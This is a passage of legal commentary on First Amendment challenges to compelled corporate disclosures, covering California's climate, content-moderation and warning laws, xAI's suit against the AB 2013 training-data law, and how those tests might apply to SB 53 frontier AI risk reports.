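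The challengers had also proposed state estimates as an alternative to Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting, but the majority rejected the idea for those emissions. The two conclusions are compatible because a company can measure its own emissions more accurately than the state can estimate them, while for its suppliers' emissions it might use the same industry averages as the state. Intermediate scrutiny also does not require the state to choose the least restrictive option.

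**Climate-risk reports.** SB 261 requires companies to predict uncertain events, including new legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their business models and plans. The majority thought this went beyond economic information and made companies express value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject, within a framework chosen by the state. WilmerHale quotes the majority as saying that the law makes companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". The majority therefore treated the reports as noncommercial speech and held that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny, because California could offer incentives for voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly.

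Direct regulation can be a less restrictive alternative to disclosure because strict scrutiny considers the burden on speech. A cap on emissions would cost many companies far more than a report every two years, but it does not make anyone say anything. Choosing disclosure because it is milder than regulation therefore does not help a state meet this test.

Judge Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he reasoned that a company's emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. He has a point, because investors might want to know almost anything about a company, including its managers' politics. The majority's category is limited mainly by the requirement that the facts also concern the company's own operations. Bennett concurred in the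 judgment on the rest of the case, so no judge on the panel voted to leave SB 261 in force.

The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction. The trial court must now decide whether Scope 3 can be severed from the rest of SB 253. The act's severability clause helps the state, but if the court finds that Scope 3 cannot be severed, the requirements that the ruling left in place could be blocked too. Any request for the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal was due by 23 November 2026 unless the court extended the deadline. The Dispute Index, which updated its account that day, listed no such request.

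The majority's reliance on a company's "own operations" is hardest to defend for Scope 2. Those emissions come from a power station that usually belongs to someone else, and companies often estimate them by multiplying the electricity they bought by an average figure for the local grid. Scope 2 therefore involves third parties and secondary data, as Scope 3 does. The best defense is probably that a company decides how much electricity it uses and has bills that record the amount. But a carmaker also decides how much fuel its cars need per mile, and the emissions from driving them, which fall under Scope 3, reveal more about its business than the emissions from powering its offices.

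### Reports about harmful speech

Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 had already applied strict scrutiny to required reports. Judge Milan Smith wrote both, and both concerned the internet.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* was about AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to post their terms of service and send the Attorney General a report twice a year. A company had to state whether its terms defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation and, if so, provide the definitions. It also had to explain how it enforced its rules and give statistics on the posts it had flagged or removed in each category. X, formerly Twitter, sued. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law.

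The Ninth Circuit reversed. It was willing to assume that the terms of service might be commercial speech, but thought the reports went beyond that, because whether and how a company defines hate speech reveals its view on a contested subject, even if the report accurately describes the company's existing rules. The law also made companies describe their policies in the state's vocabulary. A company that had never used the word "extremism" would have had to say so, and readers could easily take that as a position on extremism. The ruling covered the statistics too, because companies had to sort posts into the state's categories before counting them.

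The court said a narrower law could, for example, ask whether a company moderated certain categories of content without making it define them, or require a sample of removed posts without the reasons for removal. In February 2025, California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts of its law.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, also from 2022. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write an assessment of the risks to children, including the risk that the service would expose them to harmful or "potentially harmful" content. The business then had to plan how to reduce the risks it found, and give the assessment to the Attorney General on request. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged the act before it took effect.

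The Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment applied to the assessments even though they were confidential. In the court's view, California was turning private companies into censors for the state by making them judge which lawful speech might harm children and then act on that judgement. The court said the state could instead have encouraged companies to offer content filters, educated parents and children, or enforced existing criminal laws. It kept the assessment requirement blocked but sent other parts of the act back to the trial court, which had not done the analysis that *Moody* requires for a facial challenge.

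The court wrote that a duty to measure certain risks and report them to the government might cause no constitutional problem. It objected to this duty because the risk was that children would see speech the state disfavoured. On that reasoning, a required report about fires or chemical leaks would be much easier to defend.

*Sanchez* is hard to reconcile with that passage, since climate-risk reports cover subjects like floods and carbon taxes, not what anyone might read. The passage in *NetChoice* may have been meant for risks a company can measure and reports only officials see, while SB 261 required a public narrative that extended to business strategy. Or the later panel may have taken a broader view of which judgements a state may not compel. Which explanation is right matters a good deal for AI developers' risk reports.

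### Explanations that passed

The Ninth Circuit reached a different result on drug price disclosures in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Koh. A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report to the state when they raise the price of a drug costing $100 or more a month by at least 10 per cent in a year. They must provide figures on revenue, profit and costs, and list the factors that contributed to the increase.

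PhRMA, the industry's trade association, won in the trial court. The Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2025 because the reports contained economic information about specific drugs on the market and were therefore commercial speech. According to the summary of the decision attached to PhRMA's 2026 petition to the Supreme Court, the panel did not choose between Central Hudson and Zauderer. The requirement survived intermediate scrutiny, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, so the choice did not affect the outcome.

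The drug-price reports still counted as commercial speech, although Americans argue about drug prices at least as much as about content moderation and a manufacturer might well be embarrassed to explain a large price increase. A report about one drug and its price is closely connected to a sale, and this seems to have mattered more than the politics of the subject.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, went further in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023). When a company buys back its own shares, each remaining share represents a larger part of the business. Critics complain that executives use buybacks to raise share prices and therefore their own pay. The SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report their daily purchases, why they were buying and how they had decided on the amount. Business groups sued, arguing that a company's motives are a matter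 of opinion.

The Fifth Circuit disagreed and applied Zauderer. The court considered a company's reason for buying back shares to be a fact about the company. The rule let companies explain that reason in their own words and did not require them to say whether buybacks are good or bad. The court rejected the First Amendment challenge but struck down the rule in December 2023 because the SEC had not properly answered comments about the rule's costs and benefits.

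This reasoning needs a limit, because any opinion can be restated as a fact about the person who holds it. For example, "We expect new carbon taxes to hurt our profits" is a prediction, but "our board expects new carbon taxes to hurt our profits" is a statement about the board that is either true or false. If rewording an opinion this way were enough to make it purely factual, Zauderer could cover compelled opinions on almost any subject.

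One possible limit is that a company can be required to explain only decisions it has already made. A company that has bought back $2 billion of shares had some reason to, and its directors' papers may record it. SB 261 applied to companies whether or not they had ever formed a view on how climate change should affect their plans, so some would have had to form one before they could publish it. The limit fits *X Corp.* less well, since a social media company also has reasons for the rules it already enforces. That ruling makes more sense as an objection to the state's choice of categories.

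The courts of appeals have also disagreed about disclosure rules for content moderation. In 2022, the Fifth Circuit applied Zauderer to a Texas law that made large platforms publish moderation statistics and explain individual removals. The Eleventh Circuit applied the same test to a similar Florida law but thought that explaining every removal in detail would be too burdensome. The Supreme Court set aside both rulings in *Moody*, so neither settles the matter.

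### Warnings that the government writes

When the government supplies the exact words of a warning, the company doesn't have to make any assessment of its own. The dispute is usually about whether the words are true and how customers will understand them.

In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit allowed Berkeley to make phone shops give customers a notice about radiation. The notice stated that federal guidelines limit exposure to radio waves and that carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra might exceed those limits. It referred customers to the manual for advice on safe use. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, objected that the notice made phones sound dangerous.

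The majority read the notice one sentence at a time, found each sentence literally true, and upheld it under Zauderer. The manufacturers' manuals already gave similar advice, as federal regulators required. Judge Michelle Friedland dissented in an earlier round of the case because she thought customers would read the notice as a whole and conclude that carrying a phone in a pocket was unsafe, which the city had not shown. Berkeley lost on another ground in 2020, when a trial judge ruled that federal law pre-empted the notice.

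The court has read cancer warnings differently. Proposition 65, which California voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list of carcinogens. Private parties can sue over missing warnings and keep a share of the penalties. The standard warning describes a listed chemical as "known to the State of California to cause cancer".

Acrylamide forms when people fry, roast or bake starchy food, so it is found in crisps, toast and coffee. It causes cancer in laboratory animals at high doses, but studies of people who eat it have not established the same effect. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against new lawsuits over missing acrylamide warnings on food. It thought ordinary shoppers would take the word "known" in the warning to mean that scientists had settled the question, when they disagreed. In 2025, a trial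 judge made the injunction permanent.

In *NAWG v. Rob Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit considered several possible warnings for glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. During the lawsuit, California drafted a longer warning that described both positions and added that a person's risk depends on factors such as the level of exposure.

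The court also rejected the longer warning, although every statement in it appears to have been true. The majority thought it still gave undue prominence to one side of an unresolved scientific debate, so Zauderer did not apply. The warnings then failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could publicise its own view of glyphosate without making sellers do it. Judge Schroeder dissented. She would at least have sent the new warning back for the trial judge to examine first. She also objected that the majority relied on a decision about access to abortion when the Supreme Court had given no guidance on compelled commercial speech in consumer protection.

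The phone and glyphosate rulings are hard to reconcile. If literal truth was enough to uphold Berkeley's phone notice, it should arguably have been enough for California's longer glyphosate warning, and if the overall impression counts, Berkeley's notice should have been harder to defend. The best distinction is that Berkeley's notice described an undisputed federal standard, while the glyphosate warning described a disagreement about the product itself. But a customer deciding whether to worry about a phone probably doesn't care whether the alarming sentence describes radiation or the rules on it.

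Judges have fewer doubts about a warning when the science behind it is settled, even if the warning is unpleasant. In 2020, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered cigarette makers to cover the top half of the front and back of each packet with one of 11 warnings. Each combined a sentence with a realistic picture, such as one of a woman with a large tumour on her neck. The tobacco companies argued that the pictures were meant to frighten people rather than inform them.

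In *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2024), the Fifth Circuit upheld the FDA's graphic cigarette warnings under *Zauderer*, reversing the trial judge's First Amendment ruling. It reasoned that a picture can be both factual and upsetting if it shows a real consequence of smoking. It also held that a statement is controversial if its truth is unsettled or its subject is tied to a live political dispute. The D.C. Circuit had struck down an earlier set of pictures in 2012, partly because it saw them as attempts to provoke emotion. The Supreme Court declined to review the Fifth Circuit's decision in November 2024, but a trial judge postponed the warnings in January 2025 on statutory grounds.

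Two weeks before the cigarette ruling, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Fifth Circuit rejected health warnings that Texas had written for pornographic websites. One warning described pornography as potentially addictive. The court thought the claimed health effects were too contentious for the warnings to qualify for review under *Zauderer*. The government wrote the warnings in both cases, so the results differed mainly because the court thought the harms of smoking were better established than those of pornography.

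Courts may also reject a warning that might otherwise pass because it is too large. *A Warning for Environmental Warnings* (Sherman 2019) examines a dispute over San Francisco's requirement that advertisements for sugary drinks devote 20 per cent of their space to a health warning. In 2019, the full Ninth Circuit held that the requirement was probably unduly burdensome because the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the warning was factual.

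All of these questions arise in a 2026 lawsuit against AB 56, California's social media warning law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The law requires platforms to show users under 18 a message based on statements by the U.S. Surgeon General. The message says that social media may benefit some young people, but links it to significant harm to mental health and adds that it has not been proven safe. Users can dismiss the first warning of the day. After three hours of use, they must see a larger one for at least 30 seconds, and again after each further hour.

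California can defend the wording of its social media warning sentence by sentence, as Berkeley did, because the Surgeon General did issue a warning in 2023. The platforms can rely on the glyphosate case, since researchers disagree about how far social media causes the harms that studies associate with it. Acknowledging that social media has benefits helps the state a little, but California's longer glyphosate warning was at least as balanced and still failed. A screen that a teenager cannot dismiss also delays access to other people's speech, so it is a larger burden than a label on a packet. The state will probably find its warning harder to defend than the FDA found its cigarette warnings.

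### Whether the sorting is consistent

| Required statement | What it describes | Who chooses the words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own and purchased-energy emissions (*Sanchez*) | Past operations | Company, using a standard method | Probably passes intermediate scrutiny |
| Drug-price increases (Oregon) | Past prices, costs and reasons | Company | Passes intermediate scrutiny |
| Reasons for share buybacks | The company's own decision | Company | Passes Zauderer |
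| Climate-risk reports (*Sanchez*) | Future risks and strategy | Company, within a set framework | Probably fails strict scrutiny |
| Content-moderation reports (*X Corp.*) | Existing policies | Company, using the state's categories | Probably fails strict scrutiny |
| Risks to children online (*NetChoice*) | Possible exposure to harmful content | Company, in answer to the state's questions | Probably fails strict scrutiny |
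| Phone radiation notice (Berkeley) | A federal standard | City | Probably passes Zauderer |
| Glyphosate warning | Disputed science | State | Fails intermediate scrutiny |
| Cigarette pictures | Settled science | FDA | Passes Zauderer |

In most of the cases where the government won, the statement was closely tied to what the company did or sold, and an outsider with the right records or studies could have checked it. In most of the cases it lost, even an honest and well-informed outsider would have struggled to say what the correct answer was. Political controversy does not explain these results by itself, since the requirements on emissions, drug prices and buybacks passed First Amendment review even though all three are political subjects. Government authorship does not explain them either, since the cigarette warnings also passed, and the FDA supplied both the words and the pictures.

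*X Corp.* doesn't fit this pattern well, because an outsider could easily check whether a company's terms of service define hate speech. The court was more concerned that the state had chosen the categories and that answering would reveal a company's position on them. The phone notice also fits poorly if judged by the impression it leaves.

Some predictions are not judgements in the relevant sense. American refrigerators carry a yellow label with an estimated yearly running cost, which the manufacturer must forecast without knowing where the refrigerator will be used. The label raises few constitutional problems because regulators prescribe the test and the formula, and any laboratory can repeat the calculation. SB 261 was a problem more because companies had to decide for themselves which risks mattered and what they should do about them than because it concerned the future.

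A legislature could try to fix such a law by specifying the method in more detail, so that two companies with the same data would have to give the same answer. But then it has to choose the categories and assumptions, and companies can object, as X did, that the law makes them present the state's view as their own. This objection is weak when engineers agree on how to measure something, such as a refrigerator's electricity use, but much stronger when experts still disagree about what to measure.

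## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

AB 2013, California's training-data law, mainly requires facts that a developer could look up in its own records. Judging by the Ninth Circuit's recent decisions, that should make it fairly easy to defend. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, nevertheless sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. *X.AI v. Bonta* is one of the first cases about an AI disclosure law to reach a federal appeals court. A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

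### What the law requires and what xAI posted

The act requires a developer to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind its system, covering twelve listed topics. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed that answers on some topics would expose trade secrets. It objected to other topics only if the state wanted more than a yes or no.

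| Subject | What the summary must state | xAI's trade-secret objection |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them | Yes |
| Size and type | Number of data points; types of data point | Yes |
| Purpose | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | Yes |
| Legal status | Whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material; personal information; aggregate consumer information | Only to more than a yes or no |
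| Processing | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | Only to more than a yes or no |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used computer-generated data | Only to more than a yes or no |
| Dates | When the data was collected; when the developer first used it | None |

The act lets developers give the number of data points as a general range and does not require them to publish the data itself. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary might give her a source and a collection period to check, but the act does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

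The duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including ones that few people still use. The act exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and systems developed for federal national security purposes.

xAI did publish a summary. It takes up part of pages 10 and 11 of the company's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated 30 December 2025. In a footnote to its motion, xAI called this a "high-level, limited disclosure" that it had made as a precaution and that gave away no trade secrets. It feared that California would find the summary insufficient and demand more. The dispute is therefore about how much detail the state can require beyond what xAI has already published, and nobody yet knows how much the state will ask for.

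### xAI's three claims

xAI's first claim was that AB 2013 compels speech because of its content and viewpoint, so strict scrutiny should apply. For content, it relied on the fundraisers' case, *Riley*, and on *X Corp.*, the ruling against California's content-moderation reports.

The viewpoint argument was more unusual. xAI argued that the exemptions favour some ideas over others, because California lets developers of security and aviation models, but not creative-writing models, keep their data secret. It also cited a legislative analysis that listed identifying and mitigating biases among the law's aims. Because a model's outputs depend on its data, xAI argued, making developers reveal their sources is an indirect way to influence the views in those outputs.

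The exemptions are weak evidence of this, because they depend on a system's purpose, and an autopilot has no obvious viewpoint. The stated aim of reducing bias helps xAI more, since a developer that expects criticism of its sources may well change them.

xAI argued that the law would fail even under intermediate scrutiny because consumers care how a model performs, not what went into it. Developers already publish "model cards", short documents that report test results, and xAI's own cards include tests for political bias. In its view, only competitors have the expertise to use a list of datasets.

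xAI's second claim was that California was taking its property. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can count as property. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner tries to keep secret. xAI said its precautions included confidentiality agreements, time-limited access for employees and simulated security breaches. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint.

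xAI made the takings argument in two ways. It argued first that the law takes property outright, because the right to exclude others is the essence of a trade secret and publication ends it. Alternatively, it relied on the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), under which courts consider the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, the economic harm and the character of the government's action. xAI began developing models in early 2023, and the legislature did not introduce the bill until January 2024. The act also gives developers no way to mark information as confidential.

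The best precedent for xAI is probably *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit ruled against a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, brand by brand. *Monsanto* is less helpful than xAI's quotations from it suggest. The Supreme Court found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after a change in the law gave it notice that regulators might disclose the data. Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and xAI released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025. A court could therefore treat the data behind those models differently from any data xAI had assembled in 2023.

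xAI's third claim was that the act is too vague to satisfy due process. A law must give people fair notice of what it requires, and courts apply this rule more strictly when speech is involved. The act does not define "dataset" or "data point". xAI asked whether a dataset meant each separate collection taken from a website or a category as broad as publicly available internet data, and whether a high-level summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. It also noted that one clause refers to data used to "train" a system and another to data used in its "development", which could cover far more.

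xAI's vagueness claim was its only facial challenge to the act. It brought its speech and takings claims as applied to itself, so those claims depended on evidence about its own data.

### Judge Bernal's order

Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal trial court for the Central District of California heard the motion on 23 February 2026 and denied it on 4 March. He accepted that xAI could sue because the Attorney General had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, according to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v. Bonta*.

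On the speech claim, he first decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes his reasoning that, under Ninth Circuit precedent, commercial speech includes required statements that inform people who might take part in a sale, even if the statements do not propose one. AB 2013 gives the public information for choosing between AI models. For example, before relying on a model for medical questions, someone might want to know whether its developer had trained it on certain medical data.

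Judge Bernal rejected the viewpoint argument because nothing in the act lets California regulate or censor a model because of its data. He pointed out that one phrase xAI had quoted, about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", came from a trade union federation that supported the bill. That answers only part of the argument, because committee analyses of the bill also listed reducing bias among its benefits. His better answer was that some people may choose a model for political reasons, but they are entitled to do so, and political preference is only one of many grounds for comparing models.

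He then had to choose between *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson*. He said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. He chose *Central Hudson* anyway because the Supreme Court has made so little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. (He also wrote that xAI itself favoured *Zauderer*, which is odd, since its motion asked for strict scrutiny and did not cite the case.)

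This is probably the easiest part of the order to criticise. In the Berkeley phone case, the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* applies even when a state is not trying to prevent deception, and a trial judge in California has to follow that ruling. Any mistake did not hurt xAI, because *Central Hudson* is harder for the state to satisfy than *Zauderer*.

Applying *Central Hudson*, Judge Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he thought later evidence might show that the summaries were of limited use for important decisions, or that the state was asking for more than it needed.

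Judge Bernal added that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial interest. The idea is associated with *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), in which the Second Circuit blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont had argued only that shoppers wanted to know, and had not claimed that the milk was dangerous. Bernal thought California might be able to show an interest beyond transparency for its own sake, but he left the question open.

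The judge concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, because he did not have enough information. But the state has to justify the law even at this stage, so a gap in the evidence about whether the summaries help consumers should arguably have counted against California. The Ninth Circuit also sometimes allows an injunction when a plaintiff raises serious questions and the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour. A "distinct possibility" of winning could well count as raising serious questions, though xAI's motion relied on the ordinary test.

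The order is more convincing on trade secrets, because xAI had the evidence but did not produce enough of it. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, Judge Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's account "generalized" and "abstract". xAI had filed declarations about its datasets and security measures. But its example of a valuable dataset, a collection of legal briefs on common questions, was one that "a developer may assemble", and xAI did not claim in its motion to have assembled one. The article adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without suing. Their compliance makes it less believable that disclosure would harm developers across the industry, though xAI may still have something to lose if its data is different.

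AI Law Wiki reports that Judge Bernal also noted that xAI could sue for compensation later if the law did take its property. Compensation is the usual remedy for a taking, and courts are reluctant to block a law when money would fully cover the owner's loss. Trade secrets are harder to compensate because secrecy can't be restored after publication, and a court would have to estimate what the secret was worth to rivals who never paid for it.

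The judge was not persuaded by the vagueness claim. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him as saying that a "precise list" follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI had used the word "dataset" easily throughout its complaint. He did not think the act was vague merely because the list was not exhaustive. He left the difference between "training" and "development" data for later, when there would be evidence about how the industry uses those words.

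### The appeal

xAI filed its opening brief in May 2026. It called the order "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company argued that commercial speech only includes speech that proposes a transaction, that it had no economic motive to publish the summaries, and that *Zauderer* applies only to misleading advertising. It also tried to distinguish the Oregon drug-price case, on which Judge Bernal had relied, because the Oregon manufacturers reported to a government agency while AB 2013 requires publication.

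That distinction is not very strong, because Oregon's agency publishes most of what it receives. But the agency withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure, while AB 2013 has no trade-secret exception. This difference matters more to xAI's property claim than to its speech claim.

In July, California Attorney General Rob Bonta responded that facts which help consumers choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The state also claimed an important interest in giving the public transparency (Weld, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, 2026). In the trial court, California had argued that the law did not require companies to disclose trade secrets (MLex, *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law*). If a court adopted that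 reading, xAI would lose much of its takings claim but could keep its summary short.

Several groups filed briefs supporting the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) (LASST), a nonprofit that works on AI safety law, made the most detailed argument for applying *Zauderer*. Its brief had 28 co-signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. The Knight First Amendment Institute's separate brief, summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), addressed the public's interest in knowing how AI systems work.

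LASST compared the summaries to ingredient labels. It argued that a company's reluctance cannot make a required statement noncommercial, since food companies would often rather not disclose saturated fat and drug companies would rather not list side effects. LASST also noted that xAI's lawyer had compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, when arguing that the data was a trade secret.

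The comparison to ingredient labels fits some of the twelve topics better than others, and it helps California less as the state demands more detail. Asking whether a dataset includes personal information is like asking whether a biscuit contains butter, which a label tells shoppers. But a label usually doesn't say which farm supplied the butter or how the baker chose the supplier, and asking for the sources of the data is closer to asking for the farm.

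LASST distinguished *X Corp.* because AB 2013 does not make companies describe themselves in politically loaded categories chosen by the state. Two topics do ask for purposes: how the datasets serve the system, and why the developer modified them. LASST saw nothing controversial in either. That is probably right for removing duplicates or adding medical textbooks. But a developer might remove certain websites because it considers them extremist, and its explanation could then reveal the kind of judgement that troubled the court in *X Corp.*

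LASST argued that "bias" usually describes a technical fault. A traffic model trained only on weekday journeys will predict weekend traffic badly, and a diagnostic model trained only on older patients may miss disease in younger ones. These examples show why buyers might want to know about training data. But people also use "bias" in the political sense that worries xAI, and the act covers data that could cause either kind.

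LASST added that the summaries might also help businesses check whether a model exposes them to copyright or privacy claims, and help financial advisers check whether it was trained on information they may not lawfully use. The brief also cited research that found images of child sexual abuse in prominent training datasets. AB 2013 does not require developers to disclose whether their data contains such images, but an outsider who knows the name of a dataset can check what researchers have found in it.

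Some of the brief's other examples are weaker. LASST suggested that the summaries could show whether a company had trained its model on data associated with "AI psychosis", but none of the twelve topics covers that. Such gaps might not matter much under *Zauderer*, but they could weaken California's case under *Central Hudson*.

Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the panel appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November. The judges cited the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate disclosures, the second of which, *Sanchez*, had been issued only nine days earlier. California can rely on the *Sanchez* majority's holding on companies' own emissions, while xAI can rely on its holdings on suppliers' emissions and climate-risk reports. Judges' questions are an imperfect guide to how they will vote.

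A ruling for California would still leave open how far the state's power extends. In a March 2026 Supreme Court brief, xAI (2026) argued that the Ninth Circuit's approach to commercial speech had "no limiting principle". Under *Sanchez*, the facts must concern the company's own operations, but even that limit might not stop a state from requiring an AI company to publish the political affiliations of the people who rate its model's answers. Requiring the state to show that the disclosure has some use beyond satisfying curiosity would do more to rule out such a law, and that requirement is easier to find in *Central Hudson* than in *Zauderer*.

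### How the ruling could affect other laws

If the panel affirms under *Zauderer*, states in the Ninth Circuit could require AI companies to publish facts about their products without much evidence that publication works. Challengers would mostly have to argue that a requirement is too burdensome or that a particular answer isn't factual. The ruling would be in tension with the D.C. Circuit's decision on conflict minerals, which confined *Zauderer* to advertising and labels, so xAI would have a better case for Supreme Court review. The ruling would do little to protect laws that require forecasts or opinions, which *Sanchez* treats differently.

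Affirming under *Central Hudson* would leave states with more to prove. AB 2013 is too new for studies like those that supported the emissions law, so the state might need evidence from businesses that chose or rejected a model because of its summary. Legislatures would have a reason to collect such evidence before passing later laws. The panel could also avoid choosing a test by holding that the act probably passes either one, as the court did in the drug-price case. That seems the most likely way for it to affirm on the speech claim, because it fits the court's recent practice and requires the least new law.

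The panel might instead decide only that xAI's evidence was too weak. Appeals courts decide legal questions afresh but review the denial of a preliminary injunction for abuse of discretion, which makes a narrow affirmance easier. After such a ruling, another developer could bring a similar case with sealed evidence about particular datasets and what rivals would gain from learning about them. An unpublished memorandum would not bind later panels and would give trial judges little more guidance than they have now.

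The effect of a reversal would depend on its grounds. If the panel held that the summaries were not commercial speech, strict scrutiny would apply, and many other required publications about AI products would be at risk of being struck down. If it held that Judge Bernal had put the burden of proof on the wrong side, he might only have to reconsider the motion. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets would matter less to laws like SB 53, which let developers redact trade secrets. A ruling on vagueness would show the legislature which words to define.

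xAI labelled its case an "action seeking statewide relief", but after *Trump v. CASA* even a complete victory at this stage would probably protect only xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to publish their summaries, and xAI could read them while keeping its own data secret.

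## How the tests apply to frontier risk reports

A training-data summary consists almost entirely of facts, while the climate-risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked consisted largely of predictions. SB 53 requires both facts and predictions, sometimes in the same document, so a court could uphold some of its publication duties and strike down others. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the single section of California's code that contains all of these duties.

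### The frontier AI framework

A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. Five concern running the business: using outside standards, securing unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), responding to safety incidents, managing internal governance, and updating the framework. Three concern decisions about dangerous models: what thresholds the developer uses to tell whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews both before releasing a model. The last two are its use of outside assessors and its handling of risks from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls.

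Most of this is company policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, published before SB 53 became law, contains examples. It rated a model's biological capability "High" if the model could give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It also said that OpenAI might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Whether OpenAI had adopted either policy is a matter of fact, even though readers might think the policy unwise.

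Reports on a company's existing policies can still face strict scrutiny, as they did in *X Corp.* California chose SB 53's ten subjects, just as it had chosen the categories for social media companies. But most of the ten are much less political than hate speech, and a developer can discuss them in its own words. Models that evade oversight are probably the subject closest to the problem in *X Corp.* A developer that regards the idea as science fiction still has to write about it, although it can say that it considers the risk negligible and explain why.

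A better objection is that some companies may have no policy until the state makes them write one, as with SB 261. A developer that published a framework years ago can hardly raise this objection, but a newcomer that has just passed $500 million in revenue could. The strength of the objection depends partly on whether the state may require the underlying safety process as a rule about conduct. If it may, the developer would need a framework anyway, and publishing it would be a bit like posting a factory's fire plan.

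A court in the Ninth Circuit would probably treat most of the framework as commercial speech and apply *Central Hudson*, because the framework describes the company's own operations and matters to businesses that rely on its models. The argument for treating the passages on internal use as commercial speech is weaker, because they cover models that customers may never use. The state would have to argue that investors care about those models or that customers judge a developer by its internal conduct.

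If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI would have to do so if, for example, it rewrote its thresholds because a competitor had released a riskier model. The justification explains a decision the company has already made, and the Fifth Circuit treated that kind of explanation as factual in the share-buyback case. The state's case is fairly strong here too, because the developer chooses the reason it gives and the wording, although admitting to a weaker safeguard could be embarrassing.

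### Basic facts and outside evaluators

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. These disclosures are very routine, so *Zauderer* would probably apply. The "intended uses" requirement is slightly more open to dispute because it asks for a purpose, but a company that sells a model has usually described its uses already.

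The definition of "deploy" could cause more trouble. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition doesn't require payment, so a developer that lets anyone download its model for free could argue that the report proposes no sale and isn't commercial speech. The argument would be stronger for a nonprofit than for a company that gives away one model to attract customers for another.

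Large developers must add four summaries to the report, covering the assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else the developer did to follow its framework for that model. The last two describe past events, so an outsider with access to the company's records could check them.

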